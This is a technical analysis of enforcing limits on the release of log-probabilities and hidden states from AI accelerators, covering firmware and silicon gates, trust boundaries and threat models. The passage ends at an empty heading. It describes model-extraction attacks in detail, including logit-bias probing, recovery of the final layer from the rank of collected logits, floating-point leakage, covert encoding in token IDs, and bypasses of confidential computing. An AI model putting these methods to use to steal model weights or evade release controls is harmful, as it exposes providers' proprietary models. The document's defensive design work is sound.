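# Moving release enforcement into accelerator firmware and silicon: trust boundaries and verification

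## What release enforcement is and why it might move into the accelerator

Release enforcement is a proposed control on what leaves an AI model while it is running. A large language model computes much more than the text its users see. At each step, it produces long arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations and hidden states, and uses them to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most services return little beyond the chosen text, but some customers, such as outside evaluators, receive more of this data. Release enforcement would allow each transfer of the additional data only after a check that accounts for how much has already been released. A provider would normally run this check in its server software. Running it inside the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, would protect it from many of the people and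 programs that can tamper with a server, but would also make it harder to build and harder for outsiders to inspect.

The fullest published scheme is "execution finality", which Das (2026), an independent inventor, sets out in *Beyond Attestation*. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. Das reduces the idea to the rule that "Computation is not authority to release." In his main example, a provider runs a proprietary model on a cluster of GPUs. An evaluation partner may query the model and may also obtain at most 100 detailed log-probability responses, which give the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the tokens it might have chosen. A protected count stands at 99 when the partner requests another of these responses. The checks succeed, the count moves to 100 and the response is released.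 If the partner asks again, the model may compute the 101st response, but the response must not be released because the allowance has been used up.

The rule responds to concern about copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes the adversarial form in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a way for malicious actors to replicate a model's core capabilities without necessarily replicating its safety measures. In the basic method described in RAND's *Model Extraction*, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs from a service with no rate limits and train a copycat at a fraction of the original cost.

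Release enforcement would do nothing about the attack that RAND describes, because that attack needs only ordinary answers. Das concedes that known distillation of frontier models has mostly used only an ordinary chat or completion interface, and that a provider should not take his scheme as a remedy for that. He claims that full probability distributions, hidden states and similar material can make imitation cheaper or more faithful, and that a provider can at least control this richer channel. He gives no figures for these effects. The case for building release enforcement therefore rests on deployments where someone outside the provider has privileged access, or where the model runs on machines that its owner does not control.

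### The release sequence

The sequence begins once the model has produced the probabilities. They are then a candidate release, meaning a proposed transfer of protected model information (data under a stricter release rule than ordinary output) that nobody outside can use yet. An accompanying description lists the model, the workload, the requester, the class and quantity of output, the destination, the policy in force and the security epoch. The epoch is a generation number, and advancing it cancels every permission issued under the earlier number. Every later step depends on this description being true, because compromised serving code could label a privileged output as ordinary and so keep it out of the sequence.

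A policy check compares the description with the provider's rules. The system then reads the extraction state, the protected record of what has already been released, and refuses the request if the epoch is out of date or the allowance is exhausted. If some allowance remains, the system reserves a unit atomically, meaning that it reads and changes the count in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests arriving together when the count is 99 could both be given the one remaining unit.

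The system creates the release authority, the permission for this one transfer, only at this point. The pseudocode in *Beyond Attestation* ties it to the reservation, the destination, the epoch and a digest of the candidate's description. A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the input changes. Many digital credentials work for whoever holds them, but a release authority should be useless to a thief who wants to send something else, or to send the same thing somewhere else. The pseudocode's digest covers the description but not the data itself, so a component that swapped the data after approval might get it through. The Python program that accompanies the draft prevents this by fingerprinting both.

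The final check happens at the release gate, the first controlled boundary where the information could become usable outside. The gate verifies the authority without relying on earlier checks. If the authority is valid, the data leaves and the extraction state records the reservation as spent. Otherwise the data stays inside, and the system either resolves the reservation or marks it as unusable. A crash between reservation and release is harder to handle, and Das leaves the recovery rules to later specifications. The second check proved useful during development, when a review of the program showed that an authority created under one epoch could remain valid after the protected state had moved on to the next. Das then changed the gate to read the current epoch again at release.

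Das also runs the example against a partner who cheats. The partner first restores an old snapshot of a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one) in which the application's records show only 20 releases, but the request fails because the protected count is still 100. Reusing the authority for release 100 also fails because the system has marked it as used. Finally, the partner tries to bypass the gate, for example through a debugging interface or a transfer to a neighbouring GPU. The sequence cannot prevent this, so the scheme fails unless the same decision also governs that path or the path cannot carry the information.

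### Eight required properties

Das lists eight properties that a complete system should have, labelled R1 to R8. In plain words:

- R1, separation: computing a result gives nobody permission to release it.
- R2, binding: a release authority works only for the model, class of output, destination, epoch and extraction state that it names.
- R3, rollback resistance: restoring old software or an old virtual machine does not bring back spent allowance.
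- R4, atomic spending: two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last unit.
- R5, replay resistance: an authority that the gate has already accepted does not work for a new release.
- R6, closure of other paths: equivalent information cannot leave by another controlled route that avoids the check.
- R7, failing closed: if the required authority or state does not pass validation, nothing protected leaves through the governed path.
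- R8, attestable state: where a deployment needs it, a remote party can obtain evidence that the mechanism is present and active.

Well-written server software can deliver most of this list against a customer who has only an account, but it cannot guarantee R3 or R6 once the attacker controls the server. Someone who can restore the whole disk can also restore the count, and someone who can read the server's memory can bypass the gate. Restoring the disk also undermines R5, because the restored database no longer lists the authorities already used. The Python program correctly reports both its rollback protection and its control of other exits as "false". These two gaps are the main reasons for moving the check into hardware, and R8 matters because a remote customer cannot otherwise tell whether anyone has closed them.

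### Accelerators, drivers and firmware

An accelerator is a processor designed for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). An accelerator sits in a server, called the host, which has its own central processor, operating system and memory. The accelerator has separate memory, which holds the model's weights and intermediate results during the computation. Data moves between host and accelerator memory over a connection such as PCIe, often by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the central processor handling each piece.

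The driver is host software that controls the accelerator. It sets up memory, submits work and arranges for results to come back. In an ordinary server, whoever administers the operating system can replace or modify the driver. Firmware runs on small control processors inside the accelerator. The vendor signs it and can update it, and a properly locked device refuses firmware without the vendor's signature. The fixed logic below the firmware consists of circuits whose behaviour the manufacturer sets when it makes the chip and nobody can update afterwards.

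This arrangement is why a check in server software is weak. By the time the serving program decides whether to send the 101st response, the probabilities have normally left the accelerator and are in host memory. The program can refuse to send them to the partner, but an administrator who can read that memory, or a modified driver that copies results as they arrive, already has them.

### What confidential computing and attestation settle

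Confidential computing narrows this exposure by using hardware to protect a workload's memory from the machine's operator and the host software. On a CPU, it usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine. The host software schedules this virtual machine and supplies its resources but cannot read its memory in plaintext. Engineers also call such a protected area a trusted execution environment. Some accelerators also support confidential computing, so the model's data stays protected on the GPU.

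A customer far from the data centre needs some reason to believe that all this is switched on. Attestation provides one through a device's signed report on its identity, firmware and settings. RFC 9334, which the IETF published in January 2023, names the parties. The attester is the device or environment that produces the report, known as evidence. The verifier judges the evidence using reference values (the measurements it expects for approved firmware and settings) and endorsements, such as a manufacturer's statement vouching for the device. The relying party acts on the verifier's judgement, called the attestation result. For example, a model owner might release the key to its encrypted weights only when the verifier reports that a rented GPU server is in an acceptable state.

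Neither confidential computing nor attestation determines whether release 101 is allowed. Confidential computing shuts out the host, but the partner is a legitimate user whose results the workload is supposed to send out. In current practice, as Das describes it, attestation takes place when a session or workload starts, and it covers the state of the platform. The firmware, identity and measured evidence can all stay the same between the hundredth request and the next. Only the release count differs, and an ordinary platform report does not include it.

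In a companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, Das (2026) describes a workload that passes attestation at the start, then takes in outside data and proposes an operation. Its circumstances then change, and it proposes another. The first judgement is still useful, but it predates the facts on which the later decision depends. Das does not call this a defect in attestation. RFC 9334 already lets a relying party make authorisation decisions, and he suggests that the component that approves individual operations could itself be a relying party.

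The relying party could request fresh attestation before every release, but the attestation report would have to include the extraction state, something would still have to deduct from the allowance atomically, and each release would wait for a remote exchange. Das prefers to split the work between two paths. A slow path handles attestation, keys, policies and the assignment of allowances, at the start and perhaps periodically. A fast path then makes each decision locally, with no network round trip. Signed receipts for individual inferences, described in another recent draft, do not enforce release either, because an answer can still reach the caller when its receipt is missing.

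Das answers the objection that release enforcement is just a quota with attestation attached by setting tests that a design has to pass. A design fails if data can leave by a route that avoids the decision, if the counter only records what happened, if the exit doesn't enforce a check made upstream, or if someone can replay or restore old permission. These tests are good and strict. An ordinary software gateway fails the first because anyone who controls the host can bypass it, so it seems little more than a trial run for the scheme, although Das includes it as the first step of deployment.

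### Four stages from gateway to silicon

At that first stage, the provider adds the sequence to its existing inference service. The gateway classifies privileged exports, applies quotas and destination limits, rejects replays and keeps a log. Customers need not notice the change, because a call named ReturnLogProbs() can keep its name while the steps behind it change. The gateway is meant to stop the partner from exceeding the allowance through the normal interface. But the operating system, the administrators and anyone who breaks into the server can still access both the count and the data.

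The second stage moves the validation state and the release decisions into a confidential virtual machine or a similar protected environment, to stop the host from reading or altering them. Code inside that environment is still part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would break the guarantee. If the serving software and the accelerator's driver both run there, a flaw in either could still expose the results. Memory protection alone also does not provide R3, because the host may be able to give the virtual machine an old copy of stored data.

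In the third stage, the extraction state and the checks move into the accelerator's firmware, closer to the point where data leaves the device. Das expects this to give the driver and the host fewer opportunities to bypass the checks. A compromised driver could still request the probabilities, but the firmware would not release them without a valid authority. This works only if the firmware controls the transfer and can distinguish a privileged output from any other block of memory.

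Das's fourth stage would add dedicated circuits for state that only moves forward, atomic spending, state tied to a particular model, verification at the exit and evidence of releases. He does not say what the attacker loses at this stage. Presumably, an attacker could no longer defeat the check through a firmware bug or a validly signed malicious update, though this would apply only to functions that the circuits perform without the firmware's help.

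The common argument for all these moves is that a gate nearer the physical exit generally leaves fewer components to trust when closing the other paths. A check on the device can also avoid consulting the host's processor each time a sensitive result is ready to leave, which matters in a service built for speed. But Das accepts that an insider with privileged access to the host or physical possession of the device can generally get around software and firmware enforcement, and that anyone who steals the key behind the release authorities could forge those authorities.

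### Standing of the proposal

All of this comes from an individual submission by one person, Das, and the IETF has not adopted it. Its intended status is "Informational". Das dated version 02 of the draft 31 August 2026, and version 03 followed on 6 September, with an expiry date of 10 March 2027. The "rats" in its file name refers to the IETF's working group on remote attestation, to which the draft is addressed, but anyone may choose such a name. No later version or response from the group had been found by early October 2026. Under the IETF's standard notice, it is inappropriate to cite the draft as anything other than work in progress.

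The draft is also one of many related drafts. One has OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude in its title, though Das disclaims any affiliation with either company. The next version of the companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for GPU, AI Accelerator, DPU, SmartNIC, and Confidential-Computing Infrastructure*, added GPUs and programmable network cards to the title. Others apply the same pattern to payments, 6G networks, location data and age-restricted content. This breadth should make a hardware engineer cautious, because the pattern is general and the draft expressly excludes defining a GPU instruction set or a memory-controller design.

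Patent applications also cover part of this subject. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (Das, 2026), a notice to the IETF, discloses an international application, WO2026150382, of roughly 8,598 pages. Das says no office has yet granted any of the claims. He filed a notice for the sister draft on the same day, and version 03 lists seven published applications in all. He offers reasonable and non-discriminatory licences, possibly for a fee, but only for claims necessary to implement a specification that the IETF has adopted. No such specification exists, so the offer currently covers no claims. Even after adoption, a chipmaker's own firmware design might fall outside the offer, because Das reserves proprietary implementations for separate commercial terms.

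The only code is the Python program, which Das produced with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It keeps its count in SQLite, a small general-purpose database, and authenticates release authorities with a fixed demonstration key. All 14 of its tests passed. They cover exhaustion of the allowance, a changed destination, altered data, replay, a stale epoch and several requests competing for the last unit, among other cases. One test confirms that the program does not report hardware protection it lacks. The tests ran on a virtual machine with five virtual processors and no GPU, outside any confidential-computing environment, and nobody has independently audited the code. The results are fair evidence that the order of steps works in software in the cases tried. They are not evidence of speed, because the benchmark times Python and a local database. Das describes the overhead on a production inference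 system as "genuinely unmeasured".

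## Defining a release that hardware can recognise and count

The partner in Das's example is allowed 100 log-probability responses. To enforce that limit where data leaves the accelerator, an engineer must restate it in terms a hardware controller can act on. A DMA controller works from a source address, a destination address and a length. These values don't distinguish a list of probabilities from a paragraph of text, or one customer from another. The design therefore needs a way to classify outputs, a unit to count and a way to identify the recipient.

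### Ways to recognise protected output

The simplest option is for the serving software to label each transfer. The software has the original request, so it can label accurately, but it can also mislabel its output if the server is compromised. Das calls this "a real gap if left unaddressed" and points out that stronger cryptographic binding later in the sequence does not help.

Tagged memory attaches the label to the data's location. The firmware marks the regions that hold weights, hidden states and logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and the DMA controller refuses to read those regions without a release authority. Hardware can easily compare an address with a list of ranges, but programs on the accelerator constantly copy and transform data, and a compromised one could write the logits into an unmarked region. To prevent this, the device could mark everything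 that a program writes after reading protected memory. Since all of a model's output derives from its weights, the mark would soon cover the answer text too, and some trusted step would have to remove it.

With a fixed output format, the gate recognises ordinary output and treats everything else as protected. Ordinary output can be a sequence of token numbers, each below the vocabulary size, up to a maximum count per request. Firmware can check this without interpreting the text. However, if each token number occupies a 32-bit field and the vocabulary needs only 17 bits, a compromised program can hide 15 bits of other data in every field unless the gate rejects out-of-range numbers.

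Das says that the protected domain that verifies the release must also determine its class, or at least recheck the class independently, but he does not say how. In his Python program, the class is just one of the attributes in the candidate's description.

### Whether firmware can do the classifying

Hardware cannot reliably identify a release of logits from the values being transferred or the size of the transfer. Unaltered outputs are recognisable because probabilities add up to 1 and log-probabilities are never positive, but compromised serving code can have the accelerator scale, shuffle or encrypt the numbers before the transfer. The code can also compress them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple linear map can compress a full distribution without loss to about as many numbers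 as the model's hidden width, the length of the internal vector from which the model calculates its scores.

Classifying by origin looks more promising. The firmware would control the outgoing buffer and let only an approved sampling program write to it. Sampling picks one token from the probabilities, so it is also the natural place to remove the protected mark. If other programs on the accelerator were compromised, they would still have no unrestricted way to send out raw tensors (blocks of numbers), provided that they could not alter the sampler or write to its buffer.

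Recognising and counting releases in hardware seems feasible for text, but the firmware could not confirm that an arbitrary tensor labelled "top-20 log-probabilities" actually contains them. An approved program would have to produce each permitted type of export, and the gate would refuse everything else. Providers would lose some flexibility, because each change to the sampling code would need a new approval.

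A compromised program upstream could also encode other data in the token numbers by feeding the sampler false scores. At 17 bits per token, one hidden state of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers would take about 7,700 tokens. This is slow, but the tokens would pass any format check, and detecting the hidden data would require something like recomputing the model's output.

### How much each kind of output carries

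Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 128,256 (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*). One token conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A full vector of 16-bit logits takes 128,000 × 2 bytes, or 256 kB, about 120,000 times as much.

The table extends the calculation to responses of 500 positions, where each position is one step at which the model chooses a token. The top-20 row allows 16 bits for each value and 17 bits for its token number. The compressed row assumes a hidden width of 8,192 and 16-bit values.

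| Output | One position | One response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | 17 bits | 1.1 kB | 106 kB |
| Top-20 log-probabilities | 83 bytes | 41 kB | 4.1 MB |
| Compressed full distribution | 16 kB | 8.2 MB | 819 MB |
| Full logit vector | 256 kB | 128 MB | 12.8 GB |

A limit on the length of ordinary output would stop anyone from passing off full vectors as text, but it would protect short lists less well. An attacker who could control the token IDs would need about 39 of them to leak the top-20 list for one position, which a patient attacker might accept.

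The top-20 list also shows that the boundary can't be permanently built into hardware. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many frontier services, including Google Gemini and several OpenAI models, expose the top 20 logits, and that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, exposes any number. In tests that imitated such a service, simple classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples could use those 20 values to predict hidden attributes better than chance. Das accepts that each provider draws the line between ordinary and protected output by policy. The gate would therefore need configurable classes, and those settings would need protection too.

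### Ordinary tokens that reveal logits

Even genuine token choices can carry protected information if callers may set a logit bias, an amount added to the score, or logit, of a token the caller picks before the model selects its output. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a caller who receives only the selected token can measure the logits relative to one another by adjusting the biases until the selection changes. Their best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision. At that rate, a vector of 128,000 logits would take roughly 470,000 queries, each returning a single ordinary token.

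Those measurements give only differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a way to recover the constant from rounding errors. Computers store logits with limited precision, and the spacing between the values they can store doubles at each power of two. Chen and Gong chose biases that pushed two logits across such a boundary, so that their original size affected which token the model picked. If the possible range is known and the model always picks the highest logit, at most 52 queries recover two logits exactly. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, an adaptive version succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three serving programs.

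Chen and Gong also tested a countermeasure that subtracts the highest score from all the others before adding the bias. It removed every difference they had observed between vectors separated only by a constant, but it would not stop a caller from measuring the relative scores.

The class of an output therefore depends on both the request and the data. The gate could treat any request with a bias as protected, or the approved sampler could refuse biases. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens, or prohibiting queries that both use a bias and return log-probabilities. They add that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings, which control how the sampler chooses tokens, might also leak logits. Any such rule works in hardware only if the sampler receives its settings by a route that the serving software cannot alter.

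### Choosing the unit

A contractual limit of 100 responses does little to restrict how much data is released. If each response has 500 token positions, 100 responses contain one million probability values when the service returns the top 20 per position, and 6.4 billion when it returns values for the full 128,000-token vocabulary.

A result from linear algebra shows why this matters. In its final step, a language model multiplies a hidden state *g*, which has *h* entries, by a fixed matrix **W** with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The logit vector is *z* = **W***g*. If a collector places *n* such vectors side by side in a matrix **Q**, then **Q** = **WH**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden states. It follows that

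rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*,

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the data. For a model with a hidden width of 8,192, the vectors each have 128,000 entries but together span at most 8,192 dimensions. Once the collector holds 8,192 independent vectors, every later one is a combination of them.

Carlini and colleagues prove this bound and show that the rank equals *h* when **W** and **H** both have rank *h*. They found the rank by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction. For LLaMA 65B, whose true width is 8,192, the method gave 8,192 ± 2. The same calculation recovers **W** itself, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. In 2024 they extracted this layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Logits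 of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time.

A limit of 100 responses still allows the partner to reconstruct the last layer if the hidden states vary enough. Those responses contain 50,000 vectors, about six times the 8,192 needed, and the seventeenth response takes the total past that number. Returning log-probabilities instead of logits hardly changes the calculation, since the unknown constant in each vector adds at most one dimension.

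The harm from this leak appears modest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extract deeper ones. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that this barrier is fundamental. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a deeper matrix could change without affecting any output. Khilar is an independent researcher who tested only toy models, so the finding is at most suggestive for frontier models. The rank result is more useful for testing the counting unit than for separating safe releases from dangerous ones.

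Counting complete vectors would be better than counting responses, but it is easy to evade. The collector can recover the width from any subset of logits larger than *h*. About 8,200 of the 128,000 values at each position (6.4%) would be enough, and a rule that counted only complete vectors would miss them. Carlini and colleagues note that a limit just below the model's width would also reveal the width. They warn that a caller could divide the queries among several accounts, and that pooling the counts to prevent this creates privacy risks.

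Counting individual values seems the most robust choice. If the gate or an approved program writes the export in a fixed format, this is equivalent to counting bytes, which suits a DMA controller. 8,192 full vectors contain about 1.05 billion values, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits each, and a provider can use such figures to set its limit. The format must be fixed because otherwise a program could compress the distribution before export, and only 8,192 values per position would be counted.

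A provider could instead charge for how much each release reveals. Nie and colleagues derive a measure of the uncertainty that remains after a service reveals its top *K* raw scores:

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

Here V is the vocabulary size, τ is the lowest revealed score and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the revealed scores. The result ranges from 0, where the distribution is fully known, to 1. On a small Qwen3 model trained for mathematics, it averaged 0.908 for the top 20 raw scores. The corresponding uncertainty for normalised log-probabilities averaged 0.176, so the same number of bytes can reveal very different amounts of information. Firmware could calculate the measure from the released scores and the vocabulary size. But it is a doubtful basis for deciding how much a release should count, because the same experiments found that a student model can closely match the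 teacher's probabilities without acquiring its skill.

It is risky to count released data as less than its full amount because it seems less valuable. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that a model's logits also have approximately low rank across whole sequences of tokens. They could generate a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts, so a harmless-looking prompt does not justify counting less of the data released in response.

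Adding noise does not by itself justify relaxing the count. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits so that the collector cannot estimate the rank. Khilar added simple random noise to a toy model of width 64 and still recovered the width at every noise level tested, though the error in the recovered matrix grew with the noise. The two kinds of perturbation differ, so a provider would need to test its own before relaxing the count.

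### Streams and batches

A release can be a complete response, a segment of a stream, an exported tensor or a batch, provided that what it authorises has fixed limits. For a stream, the gate might reserve an allowance of 500 positions and deduct from it as the data leaves. If the response ends after 120 positions, the gate can return the unused allowance only if it can establish that the other 380 positions never left.

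Long streams also make revocation slower. A gate that checks the authority only at the start could keep relying on it after the provider has advanced the security epoch. Das suggests rechecking the epoch for each chunk or at intervals, but he sets no maximum delay.

Some computed data should never count as a release. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The rejected drafts can stay inside the accelerator, so a counter at the exit correctly excludes them, while a counter attached to the computation would include them. Models spread over several accelerators raise a similar issue, because the devices exchange intermediate data at every step. Das treats these exchanges as internal if all the devices belong to one protected domain. The firmware would then need a reliable list of the devices in that domain.

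Batching is harder to handle. To use the accelerator efficiently, a server processes many customers' requests in one pass, adding and removing them as they start and finish. The logits for 32 customers might sit in neighbouring rows of one block of memory, and a single DMA transfer could carry them all. Das says batching is compatible with his scheme if the release state stays correctly separated between requesters. The hardware would therefore need a trusted map from rows to requests that stays correct as the batch changes. The scheduler in the serving software normally maintains this map, and a compromised scheduler could count one customer's release against another's allowance. Separate output buffers for each requester would help, but the protected domain would still have to authenticate each request on arrival and keep its identity attached throughout the computation.

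### What identifies the recipient

The rule specifies a partner as the recipient, but the accelerator sends data to a bus address or the far end of an encrypted channel. In a confidential-computing system, the far end is typically software inside the protected virtual machine, and every customer's results may pass through it. A release authority tied to that channel would stop a transfer to a different machine, but it would not prevent the serving software from later sending the partner's data to someone else.

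Das defines a destination as a security domain, which a system might represent by a tenant identity, a public key, a protected channel or an attested receiving environment. He warns that routing information that can change may not be enough. A public key appears the most practical of these options for a chip that cannot follow the data beyond the host. The gate would encrypt each protected response so that the serving software could carry it but only the holder of the partner's private key could read it.

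Encrypting the response to the partner's key requires the accelerator or a trusted component beside it to perform the encryption, and the server can no longer reformat or inspect the response. The provider must also confirm that the key belongs to the partner and that the partner has not registered a second key to obtain a second allowance. Once the partner decrypts the data, the accelerator cannot prevent further copying.

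### How far ordinary text is enough

Das concedes that even a perfect classifier and counter would not prevent distillation from ordinary answers. Recent experiments suggest that such distillation is often sufficient for the tasks and small student models tested.

Nie and colleagues compared the routes directly. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on the GSM8K test from 4.0% to 44.6%, then used it as the teacher for a student that started from the same base model. Training the student on the teacher's top-*K* logits for mathematics prompts transferred 12% of the gain, training on full logits transferred 56%, and training on the teacher's written solutions transferred 96%. The full-logit student had closed 99% of the gap to the teacher's probabilities, so closely matching those probabilities did not guarantee the same skill at mathematics.

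The comparison by Nie and colleagues doesn't settle how much log-probabilities add to text, although in their experiment text alone left only 4% of the gain to recover. The logit methods they compared worked from fixed prompts, whereas an evaluation partner would receive log-probabilities alongside the model's own generated text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that logits convey substantially richer information than the sampled tokens.

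Results with commercial teacher models are more mixed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on written reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. On MATH, a harder test, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11.25% after training on questions and answers alone.

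Providers often withhold a model's full reasoning and show a summary instead, but this seems to offer limited protection. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reconstructed plausible reasoning from answers and summaries, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved substantially. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also expanded the summaries of closed models into approximate reasoning. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the students performed about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. These students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the experiments did not attack the providers' most capable models.

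## Deciding who is trusted and which attackers are in scope

Even a release gate that classifies and counts without error depends on the people who designed the chip, signed its firmware and have custody of the server. An engineer has to decide which of them the design may rely on before choosing where to run the check. A party that controls any component of the trusted computing base is part of that base, whether or not it wants to break the guarantee. In Das's example, the guarantee is that the partner gets at most 100 log-probability responses and no one else gets any.

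### What each party could do to the gate

The tenant in the table is whoever runs the serving software on the rented accelerator. This may be the model owner or a company licensed to run the model. The chip designer and the firmware signer are usually the same company, but they have separate rows because someone who stole the signing key would gain only the signer's power. The foundry manufactures the chip from the designer's plans, and the board maker mounts it beside memory, power and management components. Both right-hand columns assume the machine is running in confidential mode.

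| Party | What it could do to the gate | Check in firmware | Check in fixed logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Write a lax policy, raise an allowance, approve a sampling program that leaks | Trusted | Trusted |
| Cloud operator | Restore old state, read host memory, load old firmware, attach probes | Out for software attacks, in for physical ones | Same |
| Tenant | Mislabel outputs, charge one customer's release to another | Out for the count, in for the labels unless an approved program writes the output | Same |
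| Chip designer | Leave a flaw or a hidden route around the gate | Trusted | Trusted, with no repair after manufacture |
| Foundry | Alter the circuits, copy device keys if it handles them | Trusted | Trusted |
| Board maker | Add a probe or debug connection, replace a memory chip | Out only if the keys, count and gate all sit inside the chip package | Same |
| Firmware signer | Sign a version that skips the check or resets the count | Trusted | Out only for what the circuits do unaided |
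| Verifier | Accept a device whose gate is missing or disabled | Trusted by whoever acts on its judgement | Same |
| Government | Compel any party within its reach, seize the machine | In, through the parties it can compel | Same, though it cannot order a change to finished circuits |

Moving enforcement from firmware to fixed logic makes a large difference only in the firmware signer's row. Most of the benefit comes earlier, when the operator's software loses access to the data and the count.

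The board maker is easy to overlook. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, reports that the setting that turns on confidential mode can sit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. Attestation should reveal a changed setting, but a release count in a similar chip would be more exposed, because someone who replaced the chip might restore an old count without changing anything that attestation measures.

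### Trust moves to the vendor

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA stops an operator from changing the firmware. A root of trust on the chip checks the GPU's identity and its firmware. Secure boot lets the GPU run only code that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware blocks changes to that code until the next reset. An administrator therefore could not load a version of the gate that left out the counting step, but NVIDIA or anyone else who held its signing key could. NVIDIA might also sign code that counts wrongly, since a signature shows only who approved the code.

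Outsiders can do little to check how NVIDIA's firmware behaves. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University found that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undocumented and that the firmware on the relevant processors is closed. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted calls from the closed libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not determine which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk contradicts the patents. They note that the answer does not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But their difficulty suggests that a similar team would find it hard to confirm that a count in that firmware moves from 99 to 100 exactly once.

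The decision about whom to trust also covers the manufacturing chain. Each GPU's identity key goes into fuses on the chip when the chip is made, and Gu and colleagues report that only one internal processor can read it afterwards. Anyone who copied the key during manufacture could impersonate the device and its gate.

In one sense, the vendor already had to be trusted, because malicious GPU firmware could leak a model's data even if the check ran in ordinary server software. Once the check moves into the firmware, however, an honest mistake by the vendor is enough to break the count. Whether this is a good trade depends on who is more likely to attack. A cloud provider may have many administrators, some with a reason to want a particular model, while the vendor has little interest in one partner's log-probabilities and a reputation to lose. However, a misused signing key could affect every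 accelerator that accepts it, while an administrator can usually compromise only the machines they can access.

### A customer with too much access

If the provider mistakenly gives the evaluation partner's account an internal researcher's role, the serving software will let the partner export hidden states and request log-probabilities without limit. The partner can do this without controlling the server or bypassing any protections.

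If the gate takes its rules from a separate policy that still sets the limit at 100 responses, it will refuse the 101st whatever the account's role. But if the model owner made the mistake in the policy itself, the gate will enforce the wrong limit. Hardware adds almost nothing here, because a software gateway with a separate policy would behave the same way. Requiring two people to approve any increase in an allowance would be cheaper and would probably prevent more errors. The accelerator could support this rule by rejecting a policy with only one signature.

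### A cloud administrator with root

An administrator with root access has full control of the host's operating system. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for NVIDIA's confidential computing, this attacker can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, load different GPU firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or remove it. Confidential mode should keep the data secret throughout, but it does not keep the service running. An administrator who stops the machine denies the partner its responses but, provided the gate fails closed, does not learn what was in them.

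Root can also start the GPU in a developer mode. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August 2025 release notes that attestation will fail for a GPU in this mode, which protects a model owner who checks attestation before sending work.

The CPU is the weak point of NVIDIA's scheme, which needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well.

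Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, gave a malicious host full read and write access to virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The researchers exploited the way AMD's EPYC processors route memory during boot. They reported a 100% success rate and needed neither physical access nor code inside the victim's virtual machine. They could also forge the attestation reports that would normally warn a tenant. On an affected machine, the root administrator is therefore back in the trusted computing base, and a gate inside the confidential virtual machine (Das's second stage) would no longer be secure against that administrator.

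A gate in GPU firmware could withstand this attack, but only if its designer treats the virtual machine as hostile. The firmware would have to keep the count itself, accept only policies signed by the model owner, and encrypt each protected response to the partner's key before it left the GPU. The owner would also have to encrypt the weights to a key that only the GPU holds, which is not how NVIDIA's present design works. The weights currently pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU, and an administrator who can copy the whole model there does not need its log-probabilities.

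### The model's own agent in the serving software

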